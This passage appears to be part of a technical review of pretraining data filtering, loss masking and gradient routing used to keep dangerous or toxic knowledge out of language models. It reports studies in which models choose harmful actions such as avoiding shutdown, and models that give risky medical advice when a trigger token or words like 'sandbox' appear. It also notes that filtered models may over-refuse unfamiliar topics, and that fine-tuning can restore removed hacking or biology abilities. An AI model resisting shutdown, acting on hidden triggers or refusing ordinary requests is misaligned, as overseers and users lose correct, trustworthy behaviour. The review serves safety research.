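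Retraining can also restore abilities that filtering kept out of models trained on other kinds of data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without certain viral genomes, and fine-tuning it on them improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the result cannot show how much the filter had weakened those abilities. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by training an unfiltered model at every size.

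### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is a convenient subject to filter because it has a large and distinctive vocabulary, a public classifier pipeline can label it, and it makes up a noticeable share of educational web text. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is rarer and overlaps more with harmless science. Filtering out a rare subject removes less training data, but each missed passage is a larger share of the text the model can learn it from.

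Rathi and Radford also expect filtering to work less well for dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses. A filter controls only which subjects a model learns, but the concern with dual-use knowledge is what a user can do with the model. They suggest a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted users.

Filtering became more effective with each increase in model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford worry that the trend could reverse in much larger models. Such a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a classifier misses, or from examples in its prompt. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have about 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond that size.

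A search tool can also put the missing text into the prompt, which was enough for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to answer well. A model trained with tokens removed might benefit less from this text, because it has never learned what many of the words mean, but Rathi and Radford did not test this. They recommend combining filtering with safeguards added after training.

They also argue that filtering would remain useful even if larger models could work around it. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject before answering, which would give a monitoring system more text to check for signs of a dangerous request. This argument holds only if models write out their reasoning.

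### Filtering late in training

Rathi and Radford also varied when in pretraining loss masking began, using models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown. They conclude that a developer could filter early and later train the missing subject back in for a vetted version, without starting from scratch.

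This result is relevant to filters that developers have already used. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that "detect, remove, or redact" content in the pretraining corpus. The model's developers scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the text, and redacting a phone number within a page is close to token removal. Among other harmful content, they filtered out sexual material, and they plan more specific detection of individual harms in future models.

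Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of a much larger model before releasing the model's parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a report in The Next Web. To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a second version with the material left in and tested both in-house on exploiting real software flaws.

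| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The tasks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) were demanding and involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

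Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model had gained 57 points over its predecessor, and removing the material undid only about a sixth of that gain. Neither Constantin nor Maier reports whether Moonshot removed whole documents, passages or tokens, so the case is not evidence for or against token filtering.

The timing of the cuts probably limited their effect. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier writes that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in its mid-training data (text used between pretraining and the final stages) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. This left in place whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot also kept the general coding tasks, and a model that gets better at reading and writing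 complex programs will also get better at finding flaws in them.

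## Understanding harmful text without producing it

A language model that learns to predict insults also learns to write them, but one that has read few insults is worse at recognizing them. Recognition matters because chatbots receive abusive and dangerous messages and companies use language models to moderate online comments. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) gave early evidence that models trained on a smaller share of toxic text write less of it but are worse at judging whether new text is toxic.

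Loss masking might avoid the trade-off, because the model still learns to use the harmful words as context. Wang and colleagues call their version SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate).

### Reading toxic posts without learning to write them

Wang and colleagues chose OLMo 1B partly because its developers had strictly filtered its training text for toxicity, so most of what it learned about toxic text would come from the experiment. They mixed in 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit posts, about 5% of the four billion tokens in the run. The table lists the models they compared. They measured perplexity on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen.

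| Model | Treatment of the Reddit posts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Not included | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Ordinary loss on sentences rated harmless, the rest left out | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss on everything | 17.41 |
| Masking | Loss masked on possibly and definitely toxic sentences | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Unlikelihood loss on definitely toxic sentences, ordinary loss on the rest | 17.91 |

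The control is the original finished model. Wang and colleagues trained each of the other three models three times, with a different selection and order of posts each time. All four had a perplexity of about 10.8 on general text, so none of the treatments harmed the model's ordinary abilities much.

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored its continuations with Perspective API. A different classifier set the mask, so the scores do not simply measure agreement with the mask. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which gives only one continuation per prompt, so they would mostly miss toxic text that a model writes only occasionally. The tests of IF-Guide, by contrast, counted a prompt if any of 25 continuations was toxic.

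Wang and colleagues measured recognition with linear probes, the same kind of simple classifier as in the medical token filter. They trained the probes on the last layer's activations for 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and tested them on 2,000 others. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

Wang and colleagues plot the two scores and describe their order in the text, but don't state the values there. Ordinary training on the Reddit posts produced significantly more toxic writing than any other treatment. The control wrote the least toxic text, and its probe was the worst at recognizing toxicity. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so exposure to Reddit's style was not enough. Masking and unlikelihood loss both gave better recognition than ordinary training on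 the same posts.

That last result is surprising, since a model trained to predict toxic words would seem to learn at least as much about them. Wang and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps ordinary training specializes the last layer in predicting the next word of an insult, and masking leaves more general information there for a probe to find.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 150,000 instructions and answers. Recognition improved in all of them, and the two SLUNG models still had the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity. In a smaller experiment, they trained on one billion tokens and varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million. More toxic text improved recognition under both ordinary training and masking, but it increased toxic writing much less under masking. Unlikelihood loss did well with small amounts of toxic text, and masking made better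 use of large amounts. These comparisons use a single run for each setting.

### Facts about authors the model does not name

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on unwanted output that is not toxic. Their motivation was copyright, where a developer may want a model to know about protected material without reproducing it. As a stand-in for such material, they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, applying either masking or unlikelihood loss to the authors' names and ordinary loss to everything else. They then asked the models the questions, most of which contain an author's name.

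| Model | Answers containing an author's name (%) | Fully correct (%) | At least partly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Masking | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The model without fine-tuning often copied names from the questions into its answers. The masked model mostly stopped doing even that. When asked what the author Roshni Rahman was best known for, it correctly replied that "she" was best known for writing chick lit.

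Masking suppressed the names well even though no loss penalized them, probably because ordinary loss lowers a masked word's probability wherever the text continues with something else, as described earlier. The answers refer to authors sometimes by name and sometimes as "she" or "his". Only the pronouns counted toward the loss, so the model learned to use pronouns.

The masked model still learned to connect each name with facts, because the name was in the context when it learned to predict "Chick Lit". But it learned less than a model trained the ordinary way and gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers. Some of the difference may come from questions that ask for a name, which a model that avoids names can't answer in full. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked only 15 of its grades by hand.

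Names are an unusually easy case for this method because a program can mark every one of them exactly and a pronoun can replace a name in almost any sentence. Harmful content often has no such substitute, and a model can express it in words that no scorer flagged.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be bad at recognizing questions about it, and so hard to train to refuse them. Rathi and Radford tested this with the chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned the models further to refuse health questions in one sentence and respond to ordinary instructions normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds, with three random seeds per model.

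The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. The pattern was similar when the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

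Rathi and Radford suggest that to refuse medical questions, the model only needs to distinguish the tokens it trained on from those it did not. After token removal, a word such as "catheter" is missing from nearly all of the training text, so the model's representation of it stays close to its random starting point. A question full of such words probably looks very different to the model from an ordinary one, and the model can learn to refuse based on that difference.

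This would also explain why the other two methods did not help. A model trained with loss masking has read medical words throughout its training. A document-filtered model has also read many of them, in pages not mainly about medicine, but it knows too little to tell what those words have in common. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation.

They did test whether filtered models can distinguish medical topics from one another, by training linear probes to tell neurology text from infectious disease text. The probes did poorly on filtered models. On the easier task of telling medical tokens from other tokens, probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. If a developer removed both medicine and weapons chemistry, the model might therefore recognize both as unfamiliar but be unable to tell which users to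 refer to a doctor and which to refuse.

Token-removed models did well on the medical probe even though they answered health questions very badly. A probe's success shows that some signal in the model's activations correlates with the labels. For medical text, the unfamiliarity of the words would be enough to provide that signal. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it answers or knows what the text means. The same caution applies to SLUNG's toxicity probes, though the familiarity of individual words would help a probe less there.

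Toxicity is harder to recognize by familiarity because toxic text mostly uses ordinary words. The word "idiot" appears both in "I felt like an idiot for losing my keys" and in "That idiot stole my bike". A model trained on carefully filtered text has seen nearly all of these words but has seldom seen them combined into abuse. It has to read examples of abuse to learn the difference. This may be why toxic text helped recognition in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while filtered models did well at refusing medical questions without training on any medical text.

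A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse questions about a rare craft or a little-used programming language, which are unrelated to medicine but just as unfamiliar to the model. The ordinary instructions in Rathi and Radford's test cover common subjects, so the test would probably not detect these refusals.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Pretraining text also includes news stories, fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model may learn from this text how an AI assistant is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text.

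One model trained on an unfiltered corpus of 550 billion tokens. A second trained on the same corpus after word lists were used to remove documents about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent machines or non-human characters. The lists flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. Two more models trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

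Each test question described a situation and offered the model a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. Some questions had synthetic documents about similar situations, and others had none.

| Training text | Harmful choices, matching documents (%) | Harmful choices, no matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Documents about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
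| Added documents on misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Filtering reduced harmful choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model trained on them therefore reads about the harmful option together with the reasons against it, while the filtered model had read little about either.

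The differences shrank but persisted after chat and safety training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model made harmful choices 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was also safer than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away, which fits the argument that models need some harmful text in their training data. Timing seems to matter, since adding such documents only late in pretraining could leave a model less safe even after safety training.

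Each test question gives one short scenario and two possible answers. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may not match what the model does over a long task. The results also come from only one model per mixture. The models with added good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven general benchmarks.

An OpenAI experiment gives a further reason for doubt. The LessWrong post *Examples of Self Fulfilling Prophecies in AI Alignment* quotes Tomek Korbak's account of it. Training on documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's tendencies, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks where the model acted as an agent, and reinforcement learning quickly erased it. Korbak adds that bad tendencies learned from documents also faded.

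Tice and colleagues kept or dropped whole documents. A token-level version could keep a story about a deceptive AI, mask the loss on the AI's deceptive words, and train normally on the narrator's criticism of them. This would apply SLUNG's idea to text about AI. The good examples already work somewhat like this, because they describe a harmful act and then give the reasons for rejecting it.

### A masked marker made a model safer

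O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, masked a single token in documents about misbehaving AI. They wanted to limit the damage from bad examples left in a later stage of training. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model as the name of a special mode, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly in that mode and normally outside it.

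In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm. The AI, in the special mode, suggests rest and ice. According to a note that follows, in normal operation it would have told the user to seek emergency care.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt stating that the model was in the special mode. Such fine-tuning usually causes the emergent misalignment described earlier, in which a model misbehaves more widely. When tested without that system prompt, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. On six broader tests, it misbehaved 17% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the other model.

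In the main version, the loss excluded the model's predictions of the marker but counted the rest of each document, including the AI's bad advice. To test the effect of this mask, O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but without it. The two models were equally safe before fine-tuning on risky advice. Afterwards, the masked model was markedly safer when tested without the marker. It was also slightly more capable. Both models still picked up harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

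O'Brien, Young and colleagues say the reason is poorly understood. They masked the marker so that the model would learn to respond to it without learning to produce it. A model that can write the marker could in principle put itself into the special mode, but they do not report whether the unmasked model ever did. Another possibility is that learning to predict the marker from nearby phrases, such as "a special training context", also ties the bad behavior to those phrases.

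Some of their other results fit the second explanation. Telling the masked model that it was in "sandbox" mode, without using the marker, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 38%. The word "quarantine", which resembles the marker's name, raised it to 51%. If ordinary phrases can trigger the behavior even in the masked model, stronger links between the behavior and such phrases would plausibly make it more frequent. The researchers did not compare the masked and unmasked models on these prompts.

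The mask also did not remove the bad behavior. With the marker in the prompt, the model misbehaved about as much as one that had not trained on the documents. The researchers tested the mask at only one model size, and the method as a whole did not consistently help at 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results at 550 billion. Inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked as well or better in most of their tests.

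### Wrong steps in agent trajectories

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as searching an online shop and clicking on products. Developers often train agents on trajectories, which are records of every step in a task. A trajectory that ends in success may still contain wrong steps, and training on all of it teaches the agent to repeat them. Dropping the whole trajectory would lose the good steps, so some researchers mask the loss on the wrong ones.

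Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, did this with agents based on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method, called STeP, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on half of the available expert trajectories.
2. Let it attempt the tasks from the other half while a stronger model checks each step.
3. When a step is wrong, have the stronger model write an explanation of the mistake and a corrected step, and let the agent continue from there.
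4. Keep the trajectories that succeed, and retrain the original model on them together with the expert trajectories. Mask the loss on each wrong step but leave it in the context.

In one example, the task is to buy a beige bath brush, and the agent decides to look at a green one. In the next step, the agent explains that green doesn't match the request and selects beige. Training on the second step teaches the agent to notice and correct the mistake, which is only possible if it can read the first. The masked first step has the same role as toxic posts in SLUNG.

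Chen, Xu and colleagues retrained the agent with and without the mask. The table gives the average reward, where 1 means full success. "Familiar" tasks resemble those in training.

| Test | Wrong steps masked | Ordinary loss on every step |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.618 | 0.595 |
| Household tasks, familiar | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Household tasks, new | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Science experiments, familiar | 0.664 | 0.620 |
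| Science experiments, new | 0.660 | 0.576 |

The mask helped on three of the five tests, made no difference on one and clearly hurt on another. On average it raised the reward by about 0.01, which could easily be chance, since each test has only 134 to 211 tasks. The corrected trajectories mattered more. Adding just 708 of them raised the average reward from 0.624 to 0.665, even without the mask. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that household tasks tolerate mistakes well, so an agent that had learned from wrong steps could explore more.

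The mask may add little because the explanation after each mistake already labels it as one. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which masking wrong steps in synthetic reasoning problems was unnecessary when the text marked those steps as wrong. An agent that learns to make a mistake and then correct it still finishes the task, but takes an extra step or two. That would not be good enough where a single wrong step, such as deleting a file, does lasting harm.

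*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate computer programs through the screen. It collects attempts that branch from shared starting points. Failed attempts can contain correct steps and successful ones can contain wrong steps, so two models score each step, one on whether it fits the plan and the other on whether the action was correct. The loss is computed only on the actions selected this way. The earlier history is included as context, so the agent sees the errors in it but is not trained to reproduce them.

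### What a model learns from masked context

Masking worked for Wang and colleagues' toxic posts but not for the wrong words that Yuan and colleagues scattered through their training text. A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests why. They varied how well the replacement words fitted the preceding text and, separately, the following text. As prediction targets, words did less damage the better they fitted the preceding text. As context, words that fitted the preceding text better did less damage if they also fitted the following text, but more damage if they did not.

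Toxic posts usually meet this condition because people write the rest of a post, or a reply to it, with the insult in mind. A model that learns to use the insult as context therefore learns how people respond to abuse. The corrections in STeP also follow from the mistakes they correct. A plausible wrong word inserted into an article has no such connection to the next sentence, so learning to use it as context teaches the model a false pattern.

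Rathi and Radford's retraining tests suggested that masked words can also pass on knowledge that a developer wants to keep out. Kosireddy and Lucas (2026), cited by Yuan and colleagues, found that a model's internal activity still encodes which word was masked. In the TOFU experiment, the masked names remained linked to facts.

Experiments on small models can't settle how the effects of masking change with scale. A larger model may need fewer toxic examples to recognize abuse, which would make masking less useful, but it may also infer more from the text around a mask, which would make masking less safe. Wang and colleagues also didn't test how easily an attacker could turn a model that understands toxic text into one that writes it. They leave that to future work with models trained from scratch, where researchers can control all the training data.

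## What happens when the labels are wrong

A classifier that marks tokens for filtering can miss a harmful token, so that the model learns from text the developer meant to withhold, or flag a harmless one, so that the model loses some useful training. The theorem behind Token Cleaning counts both mistakes equally, which makes little sense for dangerous knowledge. A harmless word usually appears many more times in the corpus, whereas a missed passage about making a toxin may be enough to teach the model the step it describes.

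False alarms can be very common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a classifier that rated web documents for harm. The researchers rechecked 975 documents that had received the most severe rating and agreed with that rating for only 2.7% of them. They judged 61% to be harmless, typically internet domain records, safety data sheets, spam and source code. They checked only documents with high ratings, so the audit does not show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

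### Flipping labels at random

Rathi and Radford tested how much mistakes weaken filtering by adding some on purpose. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They did this at several noise levels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on each version. Before any flips, the classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is $a$ and the flip probability is $r$, the final error rate is

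$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

The last term accounts for flips that correct wrong labels. With $a = 0.89$, flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Flipping half of them raises it to 50%, and the labels then carry no information.

A small rise in the label error rate made filtering much less effective, as measured by compute slowdown, and further errors did less and less damage. One likely reason is that strong filtering depends on letting very little through. If the share of medical tokens a filter catches drops from 99% to 95%, five times as many get through, whereas a drop from 55% to 51% lets through only 9% more.

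Flipping labels at random probably understates the danger of wrong labels in one respect, because the mistakes of real classifiers follow patterns. Random flips let through a little of everything, mostly as single words scattered across the corpus. A real classifier might miss a whole topic, such as laboratory procedures described in everyday words, and the model could then learn that topic from complete passages even though the overall error rate is low.

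In another respect, random label flips may overstate the harm from a real classifier's errors, because the classifier's misses tend to be borderline tokens, which probably teach less medicine than a typical medical token. Random flips expose "catheter" as often as a vaguer word such as "patient". Random false alarms also remove a little harmless text from every subject, while real ones can remove most of one kind of document, such as safety data sheets.

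### Flagging far too much on purpose

Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it misses almost no harmful tokens, accepting many false alarms, and training a larger model on the tokens that remain. The example below uses invented numbers for a corpus of a million tokens, of which 10,000 are harmful.

| Threshold | Tokens flagged | Harmful tokens left | Harmless tokens left |
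|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20,000 | 1,000 | 979,000 |
| Very low | 300,000 | 100 | 699,900 |

The lower threshold cuts the remaining harmful text by a factor of ten and the remaining harmless text by less than a third. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains.

One study trained models of up to 521 million parameters, using loss masking at several thresholds to remove medical knowledge. Stricter filters gave a better trade-off between losing medicine and keeping other knowledge, provided the models were large enough. But at any given size, stricter filtering made models worse at the subjects they were supposed to keep, so a developer needs more computation to make up for it. The non-medical text lost is mostly whatever looks most like medicine, such as biology.

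The experiment used their best classifier, without the random flips, so it is only indirect evidence that lowering the threshold helps when the classifier is bad. A lower threshold catches a missed token only if the classifier gave it a middling score. If the classifier is confident that a dangerous passage is harmless, catching it requires a threshold so low that the filter flags nearly everything.

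A larger model may also learn more from the harmful text that the classifier misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites data-poisoning research which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If that also holds for missed harmful text, larger models need more accurate classifiers.

Some existing filters flag many documents by mistake. Tice and colleagues designed their word lists to catch as many documents about AI as possible, and models trained on the filtered text did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers consider the lists too crude for production use. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%.

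Over-flagging is riskier if training penalizes the flagged text instead of leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the 20% of the corpus that their classifier rated most medical, but trained the model to do worse only on the top 5%, where medical content was more concentrated. When they penalized only the tokens that a token classifier had marked as medical, the models were easier to retrain on medicine than when they penalized whole documents. They suspect that mistakes in the token labels were partly responsible.

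### Gradient routing

A different approach is to train on the harmful text but control which parameters learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients inside the network. The loss on a flagged token counts in full, but its gradient can change only a chosen set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Their procedure for removing knowledge has three steps:

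1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train on all the text. On selected tokens in flagged documents, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, or even make it negative, so that mainly the new neurons learn.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. Whenever they labeled only some of these stories and treated the rest as ordinary text, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other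 stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. The reserved neurons learn from the flagged text to predict text about a subject. They are also active on unlabeled text about that subject and already predict it well, so the rest of the model has less to learn from it. For example, suppose a model without reserved neurons gives the next word, "forest", a probability of 0.1. The gradient on that word's logit is its probability minus 1, or −0.9. If the reserved neurons raise the probability to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.1, so the gradient that reaches the other parameters through this logit is a ninth as large.

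Other experiments support this account. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients from only the token "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal activations. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". Absorption did not occur in DEMix, an older method that passes text on different subjects through separate parts of the model. The part reserved for forest stories was inactive on unlabeled forest stories, so it could not learn from them.

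The researchers also routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text more than the loss on text about dangerous biology. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the loss on the biology text was 0.18 higher than before deletion, and the loss on web text was 0.03 higher. The biology loss was still 0.17 higher when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect had spread beyond them. But a rise of 0.18 on a loss of about 2.6 is small, and the model probably kept most of its knowledge of virology.

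### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version of gradient routing that they call selective gradient masking. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) and a small share of the neurons. They sorted the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parameters used to make predictions | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
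| Flagged as harmful | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

Training on the second group teaches the model to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero.

Cloud and colleagues' earlier method blocks the gradient partway through the network, which also distorts the gradients of parameters further back. The main change in selective gradient masking is that it computes every gradient normally and then discards those of the parameters that should not change. Shilov and colleagues found that this did less harm to the knowledge they wanted to keep and let less of the unwanted knowledge into the other parameters.

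Their first experiment used 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to forget. They trained a 64-million-parameter model and left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabeled. With filtering, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few unlabeled stories stayed in the training data. With selective gradient masking, the loss dropped much more slowly, and with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled it almost matched that of a model trained on no Spanish.

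To measure how much Spanish reached the parameters they kept, Shilov and colleagues also trained ordinary models on the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the masked model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns from every missed token as it would in ordinary training. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and was higher in smaller models. When the researchers ran Spanish text through the finished model without masks, the gradients fell mainly on the reserved parameters, as expected from absorption.

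Selective gradient masking made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final loss was about the same as that of a model trained with a 99% accurate filter after 80% of training. Shilov and colleagues also varied both kinds of labeling mistake together. Masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did unless the labels caught all the Spanish text, and its advantage was largest when they caught 40% to 80% of it. Filtering preserved English better in most combinations.

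The conditions in these tests favor absorption. The unlabeled stories were a random sample of the Spanish ones, so they closely resembled the labeled ones, and Spanish is easy to tell apart from English. In practice, a classifier might miss a topic unlike anything it flags, and then the reserved parameters would have learned nothing useful for predicting it.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second experiment, the label errors came from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article a single label, so an article labeled as medicine could still contain a lot of biology. Articles labeled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens.

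The experiment compared selective gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is the percentage of training computation that an ordinary model could save and still match the method's loss. A penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown.

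| Test text | Weak filter (%) | Strict filter (%) | Selective gradient masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Culture, geography and history | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one but did much more damage to neighboring subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology, with a slowdown of about 100. It damaged neighboring subjects less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. The filters have negative penalties in the last row because the freed training steps were used to train the models on other articles.

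Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an even mix of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens for RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, 85 million for the weak filter, and 92 million each for the strict filter and selective gradient masking. Selective gradient masking was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering.

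### Removable modules for several subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each subject always updates its own module but updates the shared parameters only half the time. Unlabeled text uses and updates all four modules. The developer can then switch off any combination of modules.

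With complete labels, routing roughly matched filtering. With half the labels missing, the model without the modules predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% for filtering. Routing did better, but the model still learned a good deal about the restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues found that routing continued to match filtering closely in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but those runs used complete labels. They suggest that absorption explains routing's advantage when labels are missing, but they have not tested this directly.

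### Removable experts in finished models

All the methods above have to be used during pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move knowledge within a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

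1. Count how often the router picks each expert on harmful text and on general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Harmful text updates only the new experts, and general text uses and updates only the old ones. Two extra losses train the router to send harmful text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts, and use a light dose of RMU to suppress what remains.
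4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the whole model on ordinary instructions, and delete them again before release.

The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning ran for 250 million tokens, with life-science material excluded.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
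| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU on the original model, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU removed much of the rest. The deletion still made the result more durable, because the effect of RMU on its own wore off almost completely in two of the three models. General knowledge declined somewhat, with Qwen3.5's MMLU score falling from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, mostly in biology and health subjects.

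Jin and colleagues emphasize the scores from fine-tuning with the new experts attached, but only the developer can do this. The released model has no removable experts to absorb the learning, so the scores from fine-tuning without them better indicate what someone who downloads it could recover. An attacker would also fine-tune on biology rather than ordinary instructions.

REX may be more sensitive to missed labels than selective gradient masking. General text never uses the new experts during relocation, so a harmful passage in it trains only the old ones, and absorption cannot help. Jin and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as their general text, and it contains plenty of medicine and biology, which may be one reason that deletion alone removed so little. Selective gradient masking has the same weakness when a classifier wrongly puts harmful text in the confidently harmless group. But that group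 can be small (a tenth of the non-biology articles in the Wikipedia experiment), with all doubtful text left unlabeled.

### Cost, and whether the knowledge ever exists

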